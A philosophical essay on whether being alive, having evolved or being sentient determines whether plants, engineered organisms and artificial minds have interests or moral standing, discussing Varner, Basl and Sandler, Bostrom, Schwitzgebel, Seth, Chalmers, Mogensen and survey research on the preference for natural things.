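Sentientists reject the first premise, and so does Kaufman. The argument is aimed at people who grant that plants have interests and trace those interests to natural selection.

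Kaufman adds that we could tell what was good or bad for an organism even if we knew nothing about its origins. This proves little by itself, because people often judge a thing by signs of a history they haven't checked. An archaeologist may say that a sharp flint is for scraping hides, but she will take this back if she learns that a river chipped it, even though it could still scrape them. A gardener who learned that her flower had formed by chance last Tuesday might take back the claim that its nectar is for attracting bees. But it would be odd for her to add that acid is no longer bad for the flower, since acid would make its stem collapse like any other flower's. Judgements about harm seem to depend less on history than judgements about what parts are for, and Kaufman needs only the judgements about harm.

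Attfield concedes that if two organisms had the same structure and behaviour, it would be "indefensible" to deny interests to one of them just because it hadn't evolved. We can tell what is good for it because we see that it can grow, maintain itself, reproduce and be healthy. Although he says that living things flourish by developing their *inherited* capacities, by "inherited" he means only that the organism received such a nature, from ancestors or otherwise.

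### The equivalence theses

Basl and Sandler discuss two versions of the argument's third premise. Both concern things that share all their internal properties, behaviour and dispositions but may differ in their relations to other things, including their past:

- The strong equivalence thesis holds that two such things are the same both in whether they have a good of their own and in what is good for them.
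- The weak equivalence thesis holds only that they are the same in whether they have a good of their own.

The selection-history account conflicts with both the strong and the weak thesis. Suppose a wild bacterium evolved to secrete a substance that poisons its competitors, and engineers build an exact duplicate because the same substance treats malaria. A chemical then alters the substance in both cells so that it still poisons competitors but no longer treats malaria. The account implies that this frustrates a goal of the engineered cell but not of the wild one, which violates the strong thesis because the same thing has happened to both. The account also violates the weak thesis, because it implies that only the chance flower's evolved twin makes nectar and absorbs sunlight in order to survive and reproduce.

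Basl and Sandler admit that both theses are intuitive. They reject them because they are more confident that acid rain is bad for maples, and they think only selection can explain why it is.

It is coherent to say that two identical things differ because of their pasts. Davidson's example was sunburn. Skin burned by a lamp isn't sunburned, even if it is in exactly the same state as skin burned by the sun. But the two burns hurt equally and need the same ointment, so the cause determines whether a burn counts as sunburn but doesn't affect how bad it is to have. Whether acid is bad for a flower seems more like a question about how bad a burn is than about whether it counts as sunburn. Basl and Sandler's trade is also necessary only if selection alone can explain the harm to the maple. Holm's appeal to self-maintenance explains harm to both the maple and the chance flower, though it also gives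 interests to candle flames.

Rejecting the weak thesis has a stranger result when combined with Basl and Sandler's view of artifacts. On the combined view, a mug has a good of its own because a potter chose its handle for a purpose, while the chance flower has none. If someone smashes the mug and pours acid over the flower, only the mug is harmed, even though the flower was repairing its cells and turning light into sugar while the mug was doing nothing.

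This is consistent with their claim that natural origin is irrelevant, by which they mean that either nature or a designer could have done the selecting. They can still require selection. But their argument for the claim also applies to a cell that nothing selected. They held that starvation is bad for a minimal cell simply because the cell loses capacities such as self-repair, and an identical cell formed by chance would lose the same capacities. They could answer that the chance cell has no goals for starvation to frustrate. But then losing those capacities wasn't enough to show that starvation harms the engineered cell either, and they need another argument for dismissing natural origin.

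They also write that what matters is whether and how a thing is organised towards goals, not why it came to be organised that way. On their own theory, however, whether a thing is organised towards goals depends on why it came to be as it is.

The chance flower's offspring raise a further difficulty. Suppose bees visit the flower and it sets seed. A seedling grows into an identical flower, which exists partly because its parent's nectar attracted bees. If that is enough for selection, acid is bad for the offspring but was not bad for the parent. Selection might also require that flowers with nectar did better than flowers without it. A meadow of identical descendants could then grow for centuries without anything being good or bad for any of them, until a mutant without nectar appeared and died out. It is hard to believe that the mutant's failure would give all its neighbours a good of their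 own.

A theory of harm has to identify which of a maple's features makes acid bad for it. All real maples are both self-maintaining and evolved, so only an imagined case can separate the two features completely. A defender of the account may object that biologists needn't define "function" to suit events that will never happen. This is reasonable for biology, but a theory of harm has to consider such events.

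### Clones and artificial minds

How a being came into existence can affect its moral status. If a procedure during pregnancy made a fetus develop without a brain, for example, it would have affected the child's status. Bostrom (2001) holds in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that a being's moral status "is not affected by how it came into existence", which is too strong if read literally.

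That example comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which states the idea more carefully. Under its Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. A child born without a brain has the same status whether a procedure or a natural process caused the condition. Its status differs from other children's because they have minds and it does not. Under a parallel principle, what a being is made of makes no difference if its functionality and experience are the same. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting this principle to racism, but add that it doesn't imply that a digital computer could be conscious.

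Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the principle about origins by appealing to how people already think about one another. They deny that family planning, in vitro fertilisation or the selection of eggs or sperm changes a child's moral status, though all of these bring deliberate choice into the child's creation. Even people who oppose reproductive cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. Some people once thought that moral status depended on bloodline or caste, but few would now defend that view.

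These examples are good evidence that deliberate design doesn't lower a being's status. They are weaker evidence about a being with no history of selection, because a clone's heart and lungs come from evolved ancestors just as her neighbour's do. Varner could accept all these examples. He could even accept the principle itself if "functionality" meant what a thing's parts are for, since he would deny that the chance flower's parts are for anything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky clearly mean what a being can do, and on that reading the two flowers must have the same status. But the comparison with racism is convincing because people of different races think and feel alike, and it is much less convincing when neither thing being compared thinks or feels.

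Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, rely on the relevant-difference test instead of a principle about origins. By "AI" they mean an artificial being that reasons much as people do and has a similar capacity for joy and suffering. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one entity deserves some degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, a relevant difference between them must ground this.
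2. There are possible AIs that do not differ from human beings in any such relevant respect.
3. So there are possible AIs that deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. It concerns only possible beings, which might be grown in vats instead of programmed, and not any particular machine. This makes the second premise hard to attack. One objection, adapted from John Searle, Ada Lovelace and Roger Penrose, is that artificial beings must lack consciousness, free will or insight. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that none of the three argued this about every possible artificial being. Another objection is that destroying an AI matters less if somebody has a backup. They reply that people could make an AI as unique and fragile as a human being.

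Some might also argue that AIs fall outside our species or our social contract. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask us to imagine a society in which some members, unknown to themselves or their friends, were built as infants from raw materials. They have the same thoughts, feelings and friendships as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that it would be a cruel mistake to give these people a lower status once the truth came out. This example tests the importance of origin better than cloning does, because these people don't descend from human ancestors.

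In a second argument, surgeons replace a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to her psychology. This wouldn't affect her rights. If surgeons could repeat the operation until nothing natural was left, a wholly artificial being would have the same rights as a natural one. But this argument is more about material than origin. The patient was born to human parents and her life has been continuous since then, so someone who thinks rights depend on ancestry could agree that she keeps hers.

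Both arguments rely on what Schwitzgebel and Garza call the psycho-social view, that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. A being's body or design history matters only if it affects one of these properties. They point out that the well-known modern secular theories of moral status all fit this view, and that good science fiction makes it attractive by getting readers to care about spaceships and simulated people.

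The view can also account for how Swampman differs from Davidson. Swampman isn't bound by Davidson's promises because he never made them, and people who borrowed money from Davidson don't owe it to him. His lack of a past changes his social relations, but if he can feel pain, kicking him is as bad for him as it would have been for Davidson. Fred Dretske argued in 1995 that a cognitive system needs a history of selection to represent anything. If feeling pain involves representing something, Swampman might feel nothing when kicked. History would then matter only because minds depended on it.

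None of this helps a biocentrist much. Flowers have no psychology, so the psycho-social view gives an evolved flower no more standing of its own than a chance one. She could keep the form of the argument and compare evolved flowers with chance flowers instead of humans with AIs. But the second premise would then be that there is no relevant difference between the two flowers, which a defender of selection history denies. To support that premise, she has to rely on the example of the acid.

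### What makers owe to what they make

Schwitzgebel and Garza consider another objection, that we owe a being less if its origin is artificial. Suppose that a robot with a fully human range of thought and feeling costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had, since it wouldn't have existed without him. People sometimes defend eating humanely raised beef in a similar way, arguing that the steer had a good life and that the rancher wouldn't have bred it if he couldn't kill it.

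Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure whether the argument works for steers, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, who have a child, raise him happily for eight years, and then kill him painlessly because they would rather buy a boat. The couple wouldn't have had the child if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. This obviously doesn't excuse killing him, even if he in some sense owes his parents his existence.

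Schwitzgebel and Garza think that makers owe their creations more than they owe human strangers. A maker must support the being or give it a fair start in life, and must not choose features that condemn it to misery. They compare the relationship to that between parent and child or, for someone who runs a simulated world with conscious inhabitants, between a god and its creatures. They think that between employer and employee is usually too weak a model. People who buy or adopt such a being take on similar obligations. Bostrom adds that creators share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent that they controlled what sort of being they made.

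Parents have duties to their own child that they wouldn't have to another child exactly like her. Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that these duties are compatible with ignoring origin when judging moral status. The two children have the same status and would suffer equally from hunger, but different people have to feed them. Origin can therefore determine who must look after a being without affecting what is good or bad for it.

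If plants have interests, someone who moves a fern from a wood into a pot has more reason to water it than a visitor does, because she has cut it off from the rain. A potter has no such duty to a mug unless the mug can also be harmed. A maker can have special duties to a thing for its own sake only if the thing can be benefited or harmed, so those duties can't help us decide whether it can.

### Forged paintings and restored forests

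*Faking Nature* (Elliot, 1982) makes the best case for caring about where things come from. In its example, a mining company wants to strip dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to put everything back afterwards. Elliot uses "the restoration thesis" for the claim that this would restore the dunes' full value. He rejects the thesis even for a perfect restoration that no expert could detect, because he thinks part of the dunes' value is that people did not make them.

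The company's engineer might reply that two landscapes can't differ in value if they are exactly alike. Elliot says this assumes that the past doesn't count, and he gives examples in which it does. Someone who has been promised a Vermeer will be disappointed by a perfect copy. Someone who treasures a delicate carving will value it less after learning that it was made from the bone of a person killed for the purpose. And if a thief replaces the Vermeer with a copy, the owner has lost something even if he never finds out.

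Elliot treats natural origin as one source of value among several, and he accepts that other considerations can outweigh it. He agrees that disease is natural and bad, that a restored forest is much better than a plastic one, and that turning barren land into something richer may be an improvement.

His examples are persuasive, and they show that an equivalence thesis about *value* would be hard to defend. But they concern how people should regard a thing, not how the thing itself fares, so they don't show that having a good of one's own depends on history too. The thief makes the owner worse off, but it makes no difference to the paintings themselves which one is the real Vermeer. Elliot also describes a stand of mountain ash that he had long admired but valued less after discovering that people had planted it to replace a forest destroyed by fire. But another fire would be just as bad for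 the planted trees as the earlier one was for the wild trees.

Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, goes further and makes origin the boundary of environmental ethics. He argues that artifacts exist only because someone had a purpose for them, whereas natural things exist independently of human purposes. He extends Kant's rule that we must treat moral subjects as ends in themselves and never merely as means, arguing that natural things can be ends while artifacts are means by their nature. In his view, even a forest that foresters manage on ecological principles is an artifact, because it grows according to their plan. Katz thinks that when people redesign nature, they dominate it and prevent it from developing freely.

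Katz argues that Varner's appeal to biological functions wrongly excludes rivers, soils and mountains. Katz's own criterion includes them but excludes domesticated animals, engineered species and tree plantations. Sandler (2012), in *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?*, explains that such cases are awkward because people often regard artifacts as mere things, useful at best, and living things as valuable apart from their use, so people may take both attitudes toward a living artifact.

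Katz's line is hard to defend as a line between things that can be harmed and things that can't. He grants that a baby isn't an artifact even if her parents deliberately brought her into existence. If that is because she has ends of her own, a dairy cow may not be an artifact either. Domination is also bad for people largely because it frustrates their plans, and Katz insists that nature has no plans. A dam keeps a river from flowing as it otherwise would, but this is bad for the river only if a river can be worse off. Katz may still be right that people should leave wild rivers alone. He also excludes domesticated animals only from an *environmental* ethic, which leaves room for other kinds of duties to them.

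Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, finds the contrast between nature and human intention too crude, because it puts a restored wetland in the same category as a supermarket car park. The philosopher Keekok Lee had objected to all genetic engineering, but Preston thinks genetic engineering differs only in degree from what farmers have done for thousands of years. Even someone who puts a firefly gene into a tobacco plant starts with a working genome and modifies it, as natural selection does. In his view, descent with modification ends only when a synthetic biologist assembles a genome from standard pieces of DNA, and environmentalists have reason to object to this.

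The table applies five of these views to three internally identical flowers. Katz and Preston don't discuss the chance flower, so their entries give what their criteria imply.

| View | What the flower would have | Evolved | Engineered from scratch | Formed by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varner | A good of its own | Yes | No | No |
| Basl and Sandler | A good of its own | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attfield | A good of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
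| Katz | The value of a natural thing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preston | The value of a link to evolutionary history | Yes | No | No |

Katz and Preston disagree about the chance flower. Nobody planned it, which satisfies Katz, but it lacks the ancestors that Preston requires. Both answers are compatible with Attfield's, since a flower can lack the value of a natural thing and still have a good of its own.

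Preston acknowledges that his objection has force only for people who already value evolutionary history, though he suspects that most environmentalists do. Ronald Sandler and Luke Simons reply that even these people needn't oppose synthetic organisms. At most, they should conclude that such organisms have little or no natural value. Perhaps this is true only of the early generations, which don't yet have an evolutionary history of their own. Some synthetic organisms will have more natural value because they contain parts or designs that evolved.

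This seems right, because making something that lacks a certain value is different from destroying something that has it. A hedge planted last spring has none of a medieval hedge's history. That would be a good reason not to dig up the medieval hedge to make room for the new one, but not a reason to leave an empty field unplanted. A drought would be bad for both hedges.

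## Whether biology matters because sentience needs it

A sentientist would say that the drought is bad for neither hedge, because hedges feel nothing. She can still give biology a decisive role, but her argument differs from the biocentrist's:

1. Only sentient beings have interests.
2. Only living things can be sentient.
3. So only living things have interests.

If both premises are true, a nonliving machine has no interests, however clever it is. The argument doesn't show that the oak has interests, because it makes being alive necessary for having them but not sufficient. Origin is also irrelevant to the argument. An animal that engineers had assembled from chemicals would be alive and so might be sentient, but a nonliving robot could not be, even if it had formed by chance. Of the three things people mean by "natural", only being alive matters here, and only because sentience is supposed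 to depend on it.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher of biology, defends something close to the second premise. He thinks nervous systems are special, and that an artificial system would need different hardware from today's to be as good a candidate for sentience as a fly. He rejects the familiar view that some present-day AI systems may be about as good candidates as earthworms or flies.

### Cause, evidence and moral ground

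When a man goes to the dentist with a toothache, an inflamed nerve causes his pain and a swollen gum is evidence of it. But the dentist's reason to relieve the pain is that it hurts. She would have the same reason if his gum looked normal, or if something other than the nerve caused equal pain.

Biology could likewise bear on interests in three ways. It could be a cause of sentience, if only living cells can produce feelings. It could be evidence of sentience. A dog's nervous system shares an ancestry with ours, so the dog's yelp probably has a cause like that of our own cries. A program that writes "that hurts" may have learned the phrase from people's writing, so its words are much weaker evidence. Or biology could be a moral ground, if a thing has interests *because* it is alive or evolved. Goodpaster and Varner make this last kind of claim about the oak. The sentientist's argument treats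 biology only as a cause of feeling, and feeling as the moral ground for interests.

If biology is only evidence of sentience, other evidence can outweigh it, but if sentience requires biology, nothing a nonliving machine does could show that it feels anything. Saad calls the claim that experience requires biological states the "biological requirement" (*In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*), and thinks it especially crucial to whether AI systems could be conscious. Anyone who accepts it can disregard a robot's cries until she knows whether the robot has biological states.

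Most of this debate is about consciousness, not sentience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, even if none of its experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. Suffering requires consciousness, but a conscious machine might still be unable to suffer.

### Searle and Seth on what a program lacks

John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program can never be enough to produce a mind. He held that brains produce minds through their causal powers, and that anything else that produced a mind would need equal powers. Someone could run the same program on water pipes, and Searle thought the pipes would obviously understand nothing. But he also thought that if people could build a nervous system sufficiently like ours, it could obviously think.

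Searle didn't say which of the brain's powers matter, so his claim is hard to test. The neuroscientist Anil Seth tries to be more specific in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. This is a version of functionalism, which holds that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

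Seth's first group of reasons is that he finds no division in the brain like the one between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine. In the brain, however, signalling seems to depend on the material. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by diffusing through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up, so the same electrical pulse may be both a signal and part of the cell's upkeep. If what a brain does depends this closely on its material, a chip may be unable to do it.

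His second group concerns self-regulation. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Its predictions about the outside world help it find out what is there, but its predictions about heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry mainly help it keep them within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of how the body keeps itself alive. Single cells also keep themselves alive, using their metabolism to rebuild themselves, and he concludes that consciousness probably depends on life down to that level. He connects these processes through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems resist disorder, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute its larger claims.

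The two groups of reasons support different conclusions. The first counts against conscious programs on ordinary chips but not against every nonliving machine, since some experimental chips use continuous signals and depend on their physical details much as neurons do. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth himself describes integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on a system's physical pattern of causes and effects. On this theory, conventional computers aren't on a path to consciousness, but life isn't special either.

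So the case for *life* rests mainly on self-regulation. The oak is a problem for Seth here, because it also metabolises and keeps itself within safe limits. He doesn't claim that all living things are conscious, and he leaves open what distinguishes the conscious ones. If a dog feels pain and an oak doesn't, something besides metabolism must explain the difference, presumably something the dog's nervous system does. A functionalist will ask why this wouldn't be enough without the metabolism. Seth can answer that the dog's nervous system couldn't do it without being alive, but to show this he would need to know what the nervous system is doing.

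Seth also points out that every conscious system we know of is alive. But all of them also evolved and live on Earth. As with the maple and the laptop, the known cases differ from machines in too many ways to show which difference matters.

### Block on meat machines

In a 2026 paper, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", the philosopher Ned Block asks whether theories of consciousness have been too quick to ignore what the brain is made of. He distinguishes roles from realizers. Fragility is a role, since anything that breaks easily when struck is fragile. The realizer is whatever structure makes a particular thing break, which differs between a wine glass and a dry biscuit. Functionalists think consciousness is like fragility, so any realizer will do if it plays the right role. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block's alternative is that consciousness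 also requires the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations and are not themselves computations.

The post raises the worry that these underlying processes might be computations too. Block replies that at some lower level we eventually reach something that isn't computation. He is surely right, but the same is true of a pocket calculator, which can add even though its transistors are made of atoms that aren't computing anything. His reply shows that something non-computational lies beneath the computations, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on it.

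### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

The best-known argument on the functionalist side comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. Suppose that this is false, and that a silicon copy of him would organise its processing exactly as he does but feel nothing. His argument then runs as follows:

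1. Surgeons could replace his neurons with chips a few at a time, each chip responding to its inputs exactly as the neurons did. His behaviour would never change.
2. By the end he would be like the silicon copy and feel nothing, so his consciousness must either vanish at some point or fade gradually.
3. If it vanished, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, which would be unlike any law of nature we know.
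4. If it faded, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would be wrong about nearly everything he felt. At a basketball game, Joe would exclaim at the bright red uniforms while seeing a dull pink, and complain of a throbbing headache while feeling a slight twinge.
5. Joe is rational and nothing is wrong with his thinking, so it is implausible that he could be so badly mistaken.
6. So his experience probably doesn't fade, and the silicon copy is conscious after all.

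Chalmers presents this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, question the step that rules out experience vanishing suddenly. They warn against assuming that an abrupt change in one thing always requires an abrupt change in what it depends on. For example, a beam can buckle suddenly under a slowly growing load.

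Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips produce the patient's horror. This seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

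In a second version, surgeons install a silicon circuit beside part of Chalmers's brain, with a switch between the two. If the silicon produced a different experience, his view of an apple could flip from red to blue and back while he watched, and he would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it absurd, because noticing a change requires comparing the present experience with an earlier one. If the part of the brain that makes the comparison keeps receiving the same signals, introspection could easily miss a real difference.

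Seth's main objection is to the first step. Since neurons also respond to chemicals, electric fields and their own metabolic needs, he doubts that a chip could ever do everything a neuron does. Chalmers anticipated this and replied that a chip that behaves differently isn't a functional copy, so his principle doesn't apply to it. The reply protects the principle but makes it less useful for deciding what a machine could feel. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with consciousness being impossible without neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the required organisation. Chalmers and Seth could therefore both be right. The argument also gives no reason to think that a machine that processes information quite differently from a brain is conscious, even if it talks exactly as a person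 would.

### Rainstorms, calculators and aliens

Seth argues that simulating a brain need not produce experience, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet inside the computer. A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth would agree, since he accepts that computers play chess. Both examples are correct, but they don't settle whether being conscious is more like raining or adding. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similarly limited point for functionalism. Simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but that difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs the real thing, because the simulation might perform the same function.

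In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel reports an argument he developed with Jeremy Pober. They argue that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways have probably evolved in many places and out of many materials, and that it would be suspiciously convenient if only we, or only we and a few others, were conscious. Schwitzgebel notes that a sceptic can reply that this assumes consciousness best explains what the aliens do. Even if the argument works, it counts only against requiring carbon or neurons. The aliens would still be living things that evolved, and Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based.

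It is hard to say what observation would settle the matter. Chalmers suggests that surgeons could in principle install the switch in his head. He would report that the apple stayed red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But his opponents predict the same report, because the silicon circuit leaves everything he says unchanged. The experiment therefore can't help us choose between the two views.

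Seth proposes measuring whether the fine details of neurons help predict the brain's large-scale activity better than its earlier large-scale activity does alone. If they don't, brains are more like computers than he thinks. If they do, he is right that the brain's activity can't easily be separated from its material, but the details might still not matter to feeling. He also thinks the link between life and consciousness will become more credible if it helps scientists explain, predict and control particular experiences. One idea that might do this is Nick Lane's proposal that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy) and the electric fields they generate. Even if Lane is right, a functionalist could point out that cutting the power to a computer also stops its program. To answer this objection, researchers would have to show that changing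 the fields changes what people feel even when their neurons have enough energy to work normally.

### Standing without feeling

The philosopher Erica Neely also questioned the sentientist's first premise in 2014, arguing that sentience is too narrow a test for membership of the moral community and that the real test is having interests. Some people are born unable to feel pain, but it is still wrong to damage such a person's body for fun, because he has desires about what happens to it. Neely argues that a machine able to form desires about the course of its own existence would have interests too, and that we should treat any autonomous machine as a moral patient. She answers the objection that its choices would come from its programming by saying that ours come partly from upbringing and brain chemistry.

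The example shows that a being can have interests without feeling pain, but not that it can have them without feeling anything, since a man who can't feel pain can still be humiliated or frightened of losing a foot. Neely thinks the man would still have interests if he had no emotions either. But a sentientist can then ask what makes his "desires" more than a tendency to bring about certain outcomes, which a missile also has.

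Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, concedes more to the sentientist but still holds that beings without feelings can matter morally. He imagines Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on her reasons, judges what is worth doing and acts on her judgement, but she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Mogensen thinks that nothing can benefit or harm her, and so she has no interests, because what is good for someone can't leave her completely cold, and everything leaves Artemis cold.

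Mogensen argues that people could still wrong Artemis, because not every duty to a person is a duty to make her life go better. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if she never finds out and the protein would do her good, because she is entitled to run her own life, as Artemis does. Mogensen also borrows Chalmers's example of Vulcans, conscious beings who think and plan but have no emotions, pleasures or pains. Killing any number of them to give a hamster a huckleberry seems monstrous. Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone explains this, since a sea creature whose whole mental life was one low, muffled tone would have little or no moral standing. He attributes the Vulcans' standing to their autonomy.

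The example of the Vulcans gives good reason to think that a being can matter without feeling pleasure or pain. But Vulcans are conscious, so the example doesn't show whether a being with no experience at all could matter. Mogensen leaves that question open.

If Neely is right that a nonliving machine with no feelings can have interests, the first premise of the sentientist's argument is false, and what the machine is made of doesn't matter. Mogensen can accept that only living things have interests and still hold that we can wrong a machine, because he thinks moral standing doesn't always depend on interests. If so, whether biology matters depends on whether autonomy requires consciousness. He finds it plausible that it does, because seeing snow in the garden seems to justify believing that it has snowed only if there is something it is like to see it. If he is right, and Seth is right that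 consciousness requires life, then a nonliving machine can't be autonomous in the relevant sense, and biology again matters as a cause of consciousness.

A being's history might also affect whether it is autonomous. Mogensen notes that, according to some philosophers, a person isn't autonomous if someone bypassed her control over her own mind to give her values and she can't shed them. He stipulates that Artemis has the right history. A robot whose engineers had permanently fixed its values might fail this condition. But natural selection also gave people attachments they never chose and can't easily shed, such as love for their children. If only deliberate interference undermines autonomy, the robot's problem is that somebody manipulated it, and an evolved human manipulated in the same way would have the same problem.

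### If a manufactured being did suffer

Suppose Seth is wrong and engineers build a nonliving machine that suffers, or he is right and they build a living one that suffers. Someone who thinks origin matters morally in its own right might say that, because people made the machine, its suffering gives it no interest in relief.

Seth writes that if real artificial consciousness emerged, "ethical catastrophe awaits", because people might create suffering on a huge scale and fail to recognise it. He doesn't claim that an artificial origin would cancel the sufferers' interest in relief, since their suffering would then not be a catastrophe.

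Even the environmental ethicists who care most about origin hold views that don't rule out interests in a sentient machine. Varner counts desires as well as biological functions as sources of interests, so a machine that wanted its pain to stop would have an interest in relief even if it had no ancestors. Taylor thought that machines that worked as our brains do might be proper subjects of moral consideration. Elliot and Preston value natural things for their history, but this doesn't commit them to ignoring the pain of things that lack such a history.

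Katz comes closest, because he treats artifacts as means to human purposes, which would make a suffering robot a tool. But he offers this criterion only for environmental ethics. And if he exempts a planned baby because she has ends of her own, a robot that wants its pain to stop seems to have at least one end of its own too.

Even if a robot's pain had only a derivative purpose in Taylor's sense, serving its makers' ends and not its own, the robot would still feel it. Engineers might, for example, give a robot pain so that it would protect their expensive equipment. A farmer who fits a cow with an electric collar also uses the shocks for his own purposes, and they still hurt the cow.

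People told that a robot is suffering may answer that it is only a machine. They will often mean that it can't really be suffering, and Seth gives them some reason to think so. But doubt about whether the robot is in pain gives them no reason to withhold relief if it is.

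## What intuitions and surveys show

Arguments about whether things that feel nothing have interests often rest on the intuition that a person can harm a tree but not a car. Varner would have given up half of his theory rather than accept that a can opener has interests, and Basl and Sandler felt they had to explain why their own conclusion about cars sounds absurd. Philosophers have mostly tested the intuition against their own reactions to imagined cases, several set at the end of the world.

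### The last elm and the last machines

Attfield imagines the last man on Earth cutting down the last elm. Most people who think about the case feel that he does something wrong, even though nobody will ever miss the tree's shade. Attfield takes this reaction as evidence that the tree's own good counts. Varner agrees that elms have interests but replies that the elm's rarity or beauty may explain the reaction.

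Two variations support Varner. If the last man burned the last Vermeer, many people would feel much the same as they do about the elm, although hardly anyone thinks a painting has interests. If he stepped on one dandelion in a field of thousands, they would probably feel very little, although it was as alive as the elm. People may also be judging the man, because there seems to be something wrong with anyone who destroys things for no reason.

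In Basl's version, a last woman switches off her machines. She seems to do nothing wrong, which fits his view that machines have interests that don't matter morally. But Moosavi's objection to his other cases applies here too, since we would react the same way if machines had no interests at all. The comparison with the elm is also uneven, because someone could switch the machines back on, whereas a felled elm is dead. More people might object if the woman smashed the machines with a hammer, but we would then have to ask whether their concern was for the machines or about her.

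Reactions to the elm could in principle be more informative than reactions to the machines. If we could set aside the elm's rarity, its beauty and the man's character, a feeling that he had wronged it would imply both that it has interests and that they count. Indifference to the machines could imply either that they have no interests or that their interests don't count. To find out which, we would have to ask whether switching the machines off was bad *for the machines*, but people may not understand the question as philosophers intend it. Moosavi thinks that people who say handwashing is good for a chef's knife typically mean that it keeps the knife working well, not that it benefits the knife. They could mean no more than that when they say that rain is good for an elm.

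### The preference for natural things

The feeling for the elm may come partly from a general liking for whatever seems natural. Owe and colleagues report that people value animals and other parts of nature for their own sake, although much research on attitudes to nature doesn't separate this from valuing nature for its uses.

In *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005), the psychologist Paul Rozin asked American students and adults in the Philadelphia jury pool to rate how natural various things were before and after changes such as freezing, domestication and genetic engineering. Their ratings depended more on what had been done to a thing than on what it contained. Participants rated a cocker spaniel as only modestly less natural than a wolf, despite the breeding that separates them, but inserting a single gene made a plant or animal seem far less natural. The species the gene came from made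 very little difference.

A follow-up study of 196 people at Philadelphia's main railway station varied a thing's history while keeping its contents the same. Some participants rated how natural spring water was on a scale from 0 (a plastic toy car) to 100 (a tree on a mountain peak that no human had ever visited). They then rated the same water after someone had removed its minerals and put them back. The restored water was chemically identical to the original but scored about 30 points lower. Adding minerals and then removing them had a similar effect, and doing the same with the sugar in tomato paste lowered its score by about 20 points. Versions changed twice even scored slightly lower than versions changed once, although only the latter differed in content from the original. This further drop was not always statistically significant.

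In Mill's narrow sense of the word, water that someone has purified and restored is less natural, whatever it contains, so these people weren't mistaken about its naturalness. They also rated the water and tomato paste between 5 and 16 points less *acceptable*, which is harder to defend. In other research, Americans who usually defended natural products as healthier or more attractive mostly kept their preference after hearing that the alternative was chemically identical. Many then said that natural was "just better".

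The preference also follows distinctions that seem unlikely to matter to a thing's interests. In *Are additives unnatural?* (2017), Scott and Rozin found that adding pulp to orange juice makes it seem less natural than removing pulp does. If people think about genes in the same way, a bacterium with one extra gene could seem less natural than JCVI-syn3.0, whose designers removed a large part of its genome, but how natural each bacterium seems would not affect how well off it is.

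So a thing's history can change how people feel about it even when they know nothing else is different. This gives some reason to distrust the feeling that an evolved bacterium has a good of its own and an engineered copy doesn't. But Rozin's participants rated naturalness and acceptability, and someone can think restored water is less natural without having any view about what can be harmed.

### Surveys about artificial beings

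Researchers have more often studied views of moral standing by comparing very different things. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares 14 AI systems with 12 other entities, including people, animals, inanimate objects and natural entities. The researchers expected people to see a natural entity as having little mind but more moral standing than an inanimate object. Even if people do, the comparison can't show whether they are responding to its origin, its beauty, its usefulness or the fact that it is alive.

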